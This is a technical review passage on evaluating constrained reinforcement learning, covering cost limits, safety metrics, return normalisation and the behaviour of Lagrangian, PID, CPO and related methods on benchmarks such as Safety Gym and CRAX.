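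They calculated both measures, which a table of final scores would not show, for four methods at level 1. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. On the Velocity task, its cost exceeded the limit by an average of more than the limit itself, yet its finished policy passed.

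### Counting only the harmless episodes

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, start from the view that some violations should never happen at all. With R_i and C_i for the return and cost of episode i out of N, and 1[C_i = 0] equal to 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 otherwise, they define

**safety probability = (1/N) Σ 1[C_i = 0]**

**safe reward = (1/N) Σ R_i · 1[C_i = 0].**

Safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero, so an agent gets no credit for completing a task unsafely.

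These measures reverse the result of the earlier example, making agent B look by far the best even though it was the only agent with very bad episodes. B has a safety probability of 90%, while A and C have 0% because every one of their episodes includes some cost. If all three agents earn 10 in every episode, the safe reward is 9 for B and 0 for A and C.

Neither measure reflects how bad an unsafe episode is, and severity varied widely in the experiments of Wagner and colleagues. One method had a safety probability of 72% and a mean cost of 0.43 when controlling a hopping robot under a speed limit. When driving a Point robot to goals among many hazards, their own method had a similar safety probability, 68%, but a mean cost of 18. Dividing the mean cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives a cost of roughly 1.5 per unsafe episode in the first case and 56 in the second.

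Safe reward can also favour unsafe behaviour when returns are negative, for example when a robot drifts away from its goal. Replacing a return of −2 with zero because the episode was unsafe raises the score, so an agent that does badly at its task can score higher by breaking the rules. Wagner and colleagues reduce this problem by naming a method best on one measure only if its safe reward is positive and its safety probability is at least 50%.

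### Where the limit is set

All the pass marks so far depend on the limit d. Wagner and colleagues argue that where a violation means a catastrophe, such as a collision with a person, the only meaningful limit is zero. They accept positive limits for things like battery use or wear, but object that elsewhere people now adjust the limit to help the algorithm learn. They estimate that learning needs a limit of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on one of the Push tasks and well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks. A single limit of 25 is therefore generous on some tasks and so loose on others that it is almost meaningless.

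The argument is convincing for catastrophes, but a limit of zero is not always attainable. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of cars, which must cope with unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors. If every agent exceeds a limit of zero, the rule that ranks passing agents above failing ones doesn't help anyone choose among them.

Published results show how much a safety score depends on the cost limit. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared their method, which plans collision-free paths, with five earlier methods on six box-pushing tasks based on Safety Gym. They trained with a limit of 0 but marked agents as unsafe only above 10, and noted that earlier work had used 25. The table uses their published average costs to count how many of the six tasks each method passes under each of these three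 limits. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a cost penalty to PPO and TRPO, and the weight of that penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls otherwise.

| Method | Tasks passed at d = 25 | At d = 10 | At d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-planning method | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Safety Editor | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| CVPO | 5 | 3 | 1 |
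| CPO | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All 36 results | 31 | 28 | 9 |

With a cost limit of 25, three methods tie for first place and almost all results pass, but three-quarters fail when the limit is 0. The limit also changes which agent looks most useful. In the easier task with the Car robot, CPO pushed the box to the goal in 83% of episodes at an average cost of 14.44. That makes it easily the best of the five earlier methods under a limit of 25. Under a limit of 10, CPO exceeds the limit and the best of the five is TRPO-Lagrangian, which succeeded in 11% of episodes. All five fail under a limit of 0.

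Rescoring old results against a new limit does not make two papers comparable, because d is also a training target and agents learn to use what it allows. Wagner and colleagues trained several methods with limits of 0 and 15. CPO's swimming robot completed 99% of its episodes without a violation when trained with a limit of 0, but only 0.1% with a limit of 15. The second agent may have done just what its designers asked, and its score is little evidence of how safe CPO could have been under a stricter limit. The limit also affects returns. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

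Dividing cost by the limit can make an agent look safer even when its actual cost is higher. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for agents that learn from recorded data, and counts an agent as safe if its score is at most 1. For a simulated drone, the paper's method scored 0.68 with a limit of 5 and 0.41 with a limit of 20, which correspond to actual costs of 3.4 and 8.2.

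Even papers that share a limit may apply it to different episodes. To measure their trained agents' success, Yang and colleagues ended each episode when the box reached the goal. To measure reward, they supplied new goals until step 1,000, which left more time for cost to build up. CPO's average cost with the Car robot was 14.44 in the first test and 30.35 in the second, so it meets a limit of 25 only in the first.

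## Why do agents that keep within the cost limit often achieve so little?

An agent that never moves stays within most cost limits, so a safety score means little without a measure of what the agent achieved. In 2019, Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds per environment. The table gives average returns as a percentage of PPO's.

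| Method | All 18 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 106% | 144% | 116% | 69% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 51% | 15% | 57% | 37% | 5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 35% | 13% | 35% | 37% | 0% |

PPO and TRPO did not account for cost. The two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, with an average excess only 2 or 3% of PPO's, but they lost most of the return. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return, but its costs were well above the limit.

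The results for Doggo, the four-legged robot, are the most puzzling. With no constraint, PPO learned to make Doggo walk and earned high returns. The Lagrangian methods earned reasonable returns with Point, which doesn't have to learn to walk, but almost nothing with Doggo, which had to learn walking and safety together. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that other settings might do better.

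### The picture in 2026

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Point and Car had in 2019. They used ten seeds in each of 24 environments, one for each combination of task and level. The table gives the percentage of environments in which each method's average cost was below 25, and the number it won by earning more reward than any other safe method.

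| Method | How it handles cost | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Raises a penalty weight while cost is over the limit, lowers it otherwise | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | The same, with a rule that damps swings in the weight | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Tells the agent how much of the limit remains | 25% | 1 |
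| P3O | Raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts both expected cost and the size of each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Improves return while cost is within the limit, reduces cost otherwise | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method, exceeding the cost limit only once, with an average cost of 25.3. But it won only twice, both times at the easiest level. P3O won most often but exceeded the limit seven times. The percentages make the difference in safety look larger than it is, because P3O's average costs in those seven cases were between 25.2 and 29.0, while PPO's went as high as 1,245.

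A method can also win with a very low return. In the Lift task at level 3, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the floor. P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every other safe method earned even less. PPO earned 15.6, but at a cost of 136.

At the other extreme, an agent can become much safer while losing little return. On the Goal task at level 1, PPO reached 33 goals in one episode by driving through hazards, and CRPO reached 31 by mostly going round them. One episode each is weak evidence, but the averages over ten seeds show the same pattern. PPO earned a return of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4, and CRPO earned 33.2 at a cost of 24.8. CRPO therefore avoided three-quarters of the cost while giving up 9% of the return.

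### Compared with what?

A safe agent that earns 24% of PPO's return sounds like a failure, but the percentage combines two separate quantities:

**agent's return / PPO's return = (agent's return / best safe return) × (best safe return / PPO's return).**

The first factor measures how well the agent does within the limit, and the second measures how much return the limit allows. An agent that earns 24% of PPO's return has done as well as possible if the best safe policy also earns 24%, but it has missed about three-quarters of the available return if the best safe policy earns as much as PPO.

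Usually nobody knows the highest return a safe agent could achieve. The closest substitute is the highest return any safe method has reached so far, which may be too low but not too high. The next table shows both comparisons for PPO-Lagrangian at CRAX's hardest level, where it was safe on every task.

| Task, level 3 | PPO's return (cost) | Best return of a safe method | PPO-Lagrangian's return | Share of PPO's | Share of best safe |
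|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.7 (193) | 56.0 | 7.0 | 27% | 13% |
| Push | 49.5 (461) | 40.8 | 5.8 | 12% | 14% |
| Circle | 127.5 (99) | 57.7 | 53.5 | 42% | 93% |
| Velocity | 2,583 (607) | 903 | 844 | 33% | 94% |
| Height | 3,868 (54) | 2,753 | 1,984 | 51% | 72% |
| Lift | 15.6 (136) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0% | – |
| Pathway | 11,025 (37) | 4,303 | 2,076 | 19% | 48% |
| Reach | 206.2 (106) | 125.4 | 18.5 | 9% | 15% |

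PPO-Lagrangian achieved a similar share of PPO's return on Goal and Velocity. Another safe method achieved eight times PPO-Lagrangian's return on Goal, but no safe method achieved much more than PPO-Lagrangian on Velocity.

PPO's return isn't an upper limit either. On Goal at level 2, PPO earned a return of 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 and stayed within the cost limit. PPO seems to have found a poor policy. An agent that learns to avoid solid obstacles may also get stuck less often, but that can't be the whole explanation, because PPO-Sauté earned 61.3 despite an average cost of 127.

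PPO's return is also an unreliable baseline. In the Velocity task, the main difference between levels is the speed limit, which PPO ignores, so it should earn about the same at each. But its average returns were 5,376 at level 1, 5,966 at level 2 and 2,583 at level 3. Normalising by these figures would make a safe agent that earned the same return at levels 2 and 3 look more than twice as good at level 3.

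### Four possible causes

Low return within the limit can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The best safe policy really earns less | Calculate the highest return possible within the limit |
| Training falls short of the best safe policy | Look for any policy that earns more within the same limit |
| The task is unsolved even without a constraint | Train an agent on the same observations with no constraint |
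| Early costs discourage exploration | Start from a policy that can already do the task, or relax the limit during learning |

Several causes can operate at once. Discouraged exploration is also one way training falls short, but it needs its own test because longer training may not fix it. An agent that has learned to avoid the hazards, and therefore the goals among them, can keep doing so for millions of steps.

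### How much return does safety really take?

An agent that obeys the constraint must give up some return when the reward comes from the behaviour that the constraint forbids, as with a speed limit. In CRAX's Circle task, the reward is highest at a fixed distance from the centre. PPO orbited at that distance for a whole level 3 episode, entirely outside the permitted arena. CRPO had to follow a tighter loop, so it earned less reward per unit of speed.

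We can measure exactly how much return an agent must give up to be safe only if we know the highest return it could get while staying safe. We can calculate this for most of SafeOR-Gym's planning tasks, but not for a simulated robot learning to walk.

Researchers can at least vary the cost limit and measure how the return changes. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost rose with the limit in every environment, while the gains in return shrank.

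Even perfectly trained agents would show gains that shrink or stay level as the limit rises. Suppose the best policy for a limit of 15 earns 20, and the best for a limit of 35 earns 40. An agent could use each policy in half of its episodes, for an average cost of at most 25 and an average return of 30. The best return for a limit of 25 must therefore be at least 30. Writing V(d) for the best return at limit d, the same argument gives

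**V(25) ≥ ½ V(15) + ½ V(35), and so V(25) − V(15) ≥ V(35) − V(25).**

In the experiment, PPO-Lagrangian's return falls when it has to meet a stricter limit, but this does not show that it finds the best policy at any of the three limits. A method that always achieved half of V(d) would produce a curve of the same shape.

### Finding a better safe policy

A single better policy within the cost limit proves that training has fallen short. On Goal at level 3, P3O reached a return of 56.0 within the limit, so the limit did not force PPO-Lagrangian's return down to 7.0. The better policy can even come from the same method. On Push at level 1, changing one general training setting roughly tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return at almost the same cost.

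If every safe method earns about the same return, they may all have reached the best safe return, or they may all have missed it. On Velocity at level 3, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOCost and PPO-PID all earned between 844 and 903. CRPO earned 2,846 there but slightly exceeded the cost limit, with an average cost of 36.3, so the best safe return may be higher than 903.

The two-policy argument turns that failure into a pass. Suppose an agent follows CRPO's policy in 60% of episodes and PPOCost's policy, which earned 887 at a cost of 1.5, in the other 40%. Its averages are

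**cost: 0.6 × 36.3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 22.4**

**return: 0.6 × 2,846 + 0.4 × 887 = 2,062.**

This agent stays within the limit and earns more than twice as much as the best safe method in the table. PPO-Lagrangian earns 94% of that method's return but only 41% of this agent's. A limit on expected cost permits a robot to ignore a speed limit more on some days than on others, though few people would want one that did. All the safe methods earned far less on this task than the benchmark's own definition of safety allows.

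### Tasks that are unsolved without a constraint

If an agent can't do the task even when it is free to ignore cost, its low return isn't evidence of how much the cost limit reduces performance. Safety Gym includes level 0 environments to check for this. PPO, which ignores cost, earns high returns with the Doggo robot, so walking itself was not too hard to learn.

Learning from camera images is a clear case where the task itself is too hard. On the five CRAX tasks where even PPO learned nothing useful from images, a low return would not show that an agent had given up return to stay within the limit.

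On Goal, Push and Circle, the agents learned from images, but less well than from measurements. PPO and the three constrained methods tested all earned lower returns with a camera on the robot, and lower still with a camera outside it. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the cost limit, especially with the outside camera. Poor perception therefore reduced both return and safety, whereas a stricter cost limit would have reduced return but improved safety.

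### When avoiding cost prevents learning

A robot that has not yet learned its task often incurs costs before it earns any reward. If training then steers it away from the dangerous area, it may never find the reward that is also there. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this happens to CPO under a cost limit of zero.

The agent starts in one state and can move on to a second, where it can earn reward. In the second state it can act safely or unsafely, and only the unsafe action can produce a cost. The best policy is to always move on and then always act safely, but at first the agent chooses at random in both states.

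While the policy still allows some cost, CPO makes whatever small change reduces cost most. That change can make the agent choose the unsafe action less often, visit the second state less often, or both. CPO never makes the agent visit the second state more often, because that would raise cost as long as any chance of the unsafe action remained. Each update can only change the policy by a limited amount, so that chance never reaches exactly zero. If the agent initially reaches the second state in 20% of episodes, it can never earn more than 20% of the best return.

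Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to avoid this trap. At each update, it estimates the lowest cost that a small change to the policy could reach, and then requires only part of that reduction. Writing c* for the lowest reachable cost, the new policy must satisfy

**J_c(new) ≤ J_c(old) − β (J_c(old) − c*),**

where β is between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest reachable cost is 36, a β of 1 demands the full reduction to 36, as CPO does. With the β of 0.75 used in the main experiments, 37 is enough, and the update can use the remaining freedom to increase return. Wagner and colleagues proved that the ideal version of this procedure converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the best return available at that cost, in environments with finitely many states and actions. The practical version relies on approximations.

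They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of zero. The table shows seven of the methods on two of the tasks. Each percentage is the share of episodes with no cost.

| Method | Car Circle: return | Cost-free | Point Goal: return | Cost-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 2.4 | 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.5 | 86% |
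| C-TRPO (a relative of CPO) | 0.56 | 97% | −2.5 | 88% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 81% | 0.11 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 86% | 2.8 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 96% | 6.5 | 34% |
| CUP | 9.6 | 75% | 7.2 | 15% |

On Car Circle, CPO and SB-TRPO were equally safe, but CPO's return was about an eighth of SB-TRPO's, so its low return there is clearly a training failure. Point Goal is harder to interpret because the methods with higher returns were much less safe, and nobody has shown how high a return a policy could get there without incurring any cost. The comparison may favour SB-TRPO somewhat, since Wagner and colleagues tuned its β but ran the other methods with their library's default settings.

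Two further results suggest that discouraged exploration was part of CPO's problem. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each policy update and the direction that would increase return fastest. A small enough update increases return if the angle is below 90 degrees and reduces return if it is above 90. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees, while those of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly around or above 90. CPO and C-TRPO spent much of their training reducing cost without making progress on the task.

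Wagner and colleagues also trained CPO with a cost limit of 15. They reported safe reward, which counts every episode with any cost as zero, so return earned by breaking the rules did not raise the score. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 under the limit of zero to 8.3 under the limit of 15, even though only 54% of its episodes were now free of cost. Dividing safe reward by the share of cost-free episodes gives the average return in those episodes, which rose from about 1 to about 15. With the looser limit, CPO had learned to circle properly, often without incurring any cost. On Point Goal the same change helped much less, so exploration is unlikely to be the only obstacle there.

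Lagrangian methods have a different problem when the cost limit is zero. Cost can't drop below zero, so their penalty weight can only rise or stay the same. A few bad episodes early in training can leave a penalty so large that the agent avoids the task from then on.

Doggo's results in Safety Gym fit this explanation, but nobody has reported a test of this kind for it. A robot learning to walk stumbles into hazards long before it can reach a goal, so nearly everything it first learns is about cost. Starting from a policy that can already walk would separate learning to walk from learning to avoid hazards. In CRAX, a similar head start helped on the hardest Pathway task, where agents trained directly had been overcautious, but it didn't help on Goal.

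### Inactivity that looks like safety

Wagner and colleagues watched videos of their cautious agents and saw behaviour that average return and cost do not show. CPO and C-TRPO had some of the best safety scores in the comparison, but on Car Circle their agents moved back and forth near the centre instead of circling, and on Car Goal they avoided the area that contained the goals and hazards. Their swimming robots sometimes stayed in place or went backwards.

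Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, examined the same problem in driving by testing whether CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a written description, could make PPO-Lagrangian safer. During training, CLIP compared images with descriptions of good driving, such as a car staying in its lane, and of danger, such as a car about to crash. The driving policy did not receive these images. A close match with the good descriptions added a small bonus to the reward. The danger score adjusted the cost penalty, but too little to have any real effect.

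One of Tetteh and Fleming's test environments was FormulaOne-L2, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car has to follow a walled track past 200 barriers. The route has seven stages, and an episode lasts 40 simulated seconds. They ran 1,000 test episodes with policies from 20 training runs, and no car completed even one stage. This includes the cars trained with ordinary PPO, which has no cost constraint, so the task was unsolved even without one. Training lasted 1 million steps, and longer training might have changed this result.

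The methods nevertheless had very different costs, mostly because some cars drove less than others. A table of costs alone would have made some methods look much safer than others. Across the averages of six methods, cost had a correlation of 0.99 with net progress along the track and 0.98 with distance travelled, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising line.

There are only six points, and the pattern depends largely on two of them, PPO and one version of PPO-Lagrangian. The cars using the other four methods all travelled about the same distance, between 1.9 and 2.3 units, yet the highest of their average costs was 2.5 times the lowest, so distance doesn't explain every difference in cost. Even so, a lower cost is very weak evidence of safer driving when no car makes much progress.

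Return can also be misleading if it includes rewards that the researchers added to help training. One group of agents with the CLIP bonus had an average return of 31.8 late in training on FormulaOne-L2. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the finished policies using only the environment's own reward, the average was 0.06.

Their results on MetaDrive, the simulator with generated roads and traffic, were mixed. Its Easy, Medium and Hard settings have progressively longer roads and denser traffic. Tetteh and Fleming trained 3, 5 and 10 seeds per method on these settings and tested each finished policy in 50 episodes. The cost limit was 25, and they called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. Each cell gives the figure for PPO-Lagrangian alone, then the figure for PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP.

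| Setting | Catastrophe rate | Violation rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% → 32.7% | 18.0% → 38.7% | −307 → −845 |
| Medium | 26.0% → 28.0% | 32.8% → 36.0% | −794 → −543 |
| Hard | 31.6% → 19.4% | 39.2% → 26.0% | −653 → −468 |

CLIP made the agents less safe on Easy, made no clear difference on Medium and made them safer on Hard. It also made no clear difference on a separate task from Bullet-Safety-Gym. Tetteh and Fleming could not explain why the effect changed direction. Road length and traffic density rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Results also varied enough between repeated training runs that the size of the improvement on Hard is uncertain.

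The Hard result looks like a success on every measure in the table, but many of those agents did very little. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20. Without it, only 5.2% did. Since none of these episodes can be a catastrophe, leaving them out gives a rough idea of how much inactivity contributed:

**PPO-Lagrangian alone: 31.6 / (100 − 5.2) = 33%**

**PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP: 19.4 / (100 − 28.6) = 27%.**

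The improvement shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6. The calculation is crude, because some of the excluded episodes may have been easy and the car may have driven sensibly in them. But it suggests inactivity could account for about half of the improvement.

The higher average return could come from cars that hardly move, since a return of about zero raises an average of −653. The CLIP bonus may even have encouraged this behaviour, because a car standing in a clear lane can look safe and collect the bonus at every step. Tetteh and Fleming had hoped that CLIP would recognise danger before a crash, but on FormulaOne-L2 its danger score was on average lower shortly before a collision than at other times. They did not measure this on MetaDrive.

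Researchers would expose most of these cases if they reported a measure of progress beside cost, such as route stages completed, distance covered or goals reached. Dividing cost by distance can be misleading, because a car that drives in circles on an empty stretch of road would have a low ratio without making progress.

### Limits that make no difference

The opposite problem arises when a task is so forgiving that an agent can ignore cost and still pass. PPO did this on CRAX's Height and Pathway tasks at level 1 and on Pathway at level 2. Every constrained method also passed in these three environments.

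The returns are more informative because PPO's policy is safe in these environments. The best safe return is therefore at least as high as PPO's, so none of the gap in return between PPO and a constrained method can be necessary for safety.

| Method | Height, level 1 | Pathway, level 1 | Pathway, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,230 | 8,262 | 10,434 |
| P3O | 2,329 | 9,137 | 7,461 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,793 | 8,974 | 6,823 |
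| PPO-PID | 3,717 | 4,633 | 4,186 |
| FOCOPS | 2,564 | 877 | 856 |
| CRPO | 1,847 | 1,147 | 785 |

P3O and PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than PPO on Pathway at level 1. In the other two environments, every constrained method in the table earned at least 28% less than PPO, and on Pathway at level 2, FOCOPS and CRPO earned over 90% less. A researcher who saw only their low costs and low returns might conclude that safe walking is slow, even though PPO walked much further within the same limit.

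PPO-Lagrangian's losses are surprising because its penalty weight starts at zero and should stay there while cost is within the limit. One possible explanation is that CRAX adjusts the weight by comparing cost per step with the limit divided by the length of a full episode. On Pathway, the limit is 25 and a full episode has 2,000 steps, so the permitted rate is 0.0125 per step. A robot that falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 5 is far below the limit, but its cost per step is 0.05, four times the permitted rate. The penalty weight would then rise early in training, when the robot falls often, and make it harder for the robot to learn to walk.

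## How much of a score comes from the training method?

Papers usually credit a safety score to the rule that handles the cost limit, such as "Lagrangian" or "CPO". The score also depends on the base algorithm, its settings, the starting policy and which runs the researchers report. When researchers vary these separately, some well-known differences between methods shrink or reverse.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

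Lagrangian methods replace the constrained problem with

**max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).**

Here λ is the penalty weight, called the multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. The base algorithm improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and then the multiplier changes by

**λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d)),**

where α is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Since only the training signal changes, researchers can add the method to PPO or SAC with little extra code.

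The weakness is delay. Suppose d is 25, α is 0.02, and each policy update lowers the cost by 50(λ − 1), which means the cost rises when λ is below 1. Training starts with a cost of 45 and λ = 1.

| Update | Cost before | New λ | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 25 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.6 | 45 |
| 6 | 45 | 1.0 | 45 |

After the first update the cost is at the limit, but the multiplier is still 1.4 and pushes the cost down to 5. By the time the multiplier has come down, the agent is far too cautious. The multiplier then falls too low, and the cost rises above the limit again. After six updates both are back at their starting values. Real policies respond less regularly, but *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation near the limit as common.

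The cost averages 25 over the cycle, but the final policy's cost may be 5, 25 or 45, depending on when training stops. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out the same gap in the theory. The usual guarantees apply to a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random, whereas practitioners normally keep only the last one.

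### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the multiplier as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The plain update adds up all past errors, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which reacts to the current error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its trend. With e = J_c − d, the multiplier becomes

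**λ = max(0, K_p · e + K_i · (sum of past e) + K_d · (change in e)).**

The gains K_p, K_i and K_d set the strength of each term. The next table shows the cost after each update in the example above with only a proportional term added.

| K_p | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain update) | 45 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 29 | 24 |
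| 0.04 | 45 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With a gain of 0.01 the swings die out, but with a gain of 0.04 the controller overcorrects and the cost jumps between 0 and 50 until training ends.

PID implementations often also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a multiplier of 9 gives weights of 0.1 on return and 0.9 on cost instead of 1 and 9. *CSPO* (2026) explains that this keeps the direction of the policy update while controlling its size. This rescaling can help training even without PID, so a comparison in which only one method uses it doesn't isolate the effect of the controller.

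### Other ways to handle the limit

CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. Each update solves a small optimisation problem to find the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose behaviour stays close to the current policy's. TRPO uses the same closeness requirement, called a trust region. If the current cost is 22 and the limit is 25, CPO can accept up to 3 more units of cost to increase return. If no nearby policy is within the limit, CPO ignores return for that step and only reduces cost, which is what trapped it in the example from Wagner and colleagues. Every update relies on estimates extrapolated from the latest batch of episodes.

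Penalty methods such as P3O charge only for cost above the limit, and maximise

**J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d).**

In CRAX, the weight κ starts at 0.01, and P3O multiplies it by 1.1 when the agent breaks the limit and by 0.9 when it does not. κ therefore reaches 1 only after 49 violations in a row. This slow start may be why P3O learned quickly in CRAX but broke the limit so much while learning.

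The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier λ with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. When the agent's cost J_c is over the limit d, the effective weight on cost is λ + β(J_c − d), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The β term changes immediately with the excess, much like the proportional term in a PID controller.

CRPO switches between increasing return and reducing cost, without a multiplier or a penalty, and this keeps its cost very close to the limit. In the nine CRAX environments for Goal, Push and Circle, its average costs were all between 24.4 and 26.3. Six of the nine counted as failures, though none exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 1.3. A designer who wanted CRPO to pass more often could train it with a limit of 23.

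Sauté adds the unused part of the cost limit to the agent's sensor readings, and once none is left, the agent receives a penalty instead of its normal reward. If two robots are at the edge of the same hazard, one with 20 units of cost left and the other with 1, an ordinary policy has to treat them alike, but a Sauté policy can send the first across and the second around. The method depends heavily on a setting called the budget discount, which Tomilin and colleagues tested at three values on three tasks. At 0.95, the agents ignored the limit and had costs of 84 to 102. At 0.999, costs were between 0.2 and 11.4, but returns on Goal and Push were below zero.

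### What happened to CPO

"Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) reported that CPO enforced constraints reliably, and did so better than a Lagrangian method. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods enforced constraints more reliably than CPO on Safety Gym. The table gives constraint violations, normalised so that PPO scores 1.

| Method | All 18 environments | Point | Car | Doggo |
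|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. The experimenters' unfamiliarity with CPO probably doesn't explain this, since Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's estimates and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks. Estimation error is a plausible cause, because each batch for Point and Car contained only 30 episodes (30,000 steps). If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 50, an average over 30 of them is typically off by about 9, more than a third of the limit of 25. Lagrangian methods face the same noise, but they carry their multiplier over from one update to the next. If the cost stays 5 above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until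 the excess disappears. CPO starts its calculation afresh at each update, so a consistent error in its predictions can persist.

Ray and colleagues' comparison has weaknesses. It relied on three seeds and hand tuning, and it left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version of CPO had used to shape its costs. *GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark, nevertheless produced a similar pattern. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO and its relatives kept more of the reward but were less safe, especially with complex robots. However, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

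### Does better control of the multiplier help?

Stooke and colleagues reported that PID set a new state of the art on Safety Gym. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL*, which introduced the Sauté method, found no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after extensive tuning. On its car navigation task, *Saute RL* gives mean costs during training of 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian, with the same return. But the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write that PID frequently fails to beat the plain update in practice. They cite a 2025 EurIPS workshop paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

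CRAX suggests one reason the verdicts differ. During training at level 1, PPO-PID exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did. PID was designed to make this improvement, but most of it does not appear in a table of final scores. A researcher who cares about harm during training could reasonably prefer PID, while one who trains in a simulator and uses only the finished policy has little reason to.

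How much tuning PID needs also depends on the problem. On three CRAX tasks with a single limit, changing the integral gain a hundredfold moved the average cost by less than 1. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID on a task with several limits that affect one another, and only a narrow range of gains kept costs near the limits.

Active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC, is a more elaborate alternative. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use it to avoid sudden corrections early in training. Instead of aiming for the limit at once, the controller aims for a target that slides down to it. If the cost starts out steady at 100, the target at time t is

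**r(t) = 25 + 75 (1 + ct) e^(−ct),**

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, the target is about 80 at t = 10 and 28 at t = 50. The controller also keeps a running estimate of everything else that moves the cost, including noise and the policy's own changes, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. Zhang and colleagues prove that PID is a special case of their update.

### The algorithm underneath

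The ADRC experiments are especially useful because they combine each way of setting the multiplier with four base algorithms: PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3. DDPG and TD3 reuse stored experience, as SAC does. The table shows how often the cost exceeded the limit during training.

| Base algorithm | Car Push: plain | PID | ADRC | Racecar Goal: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
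| TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
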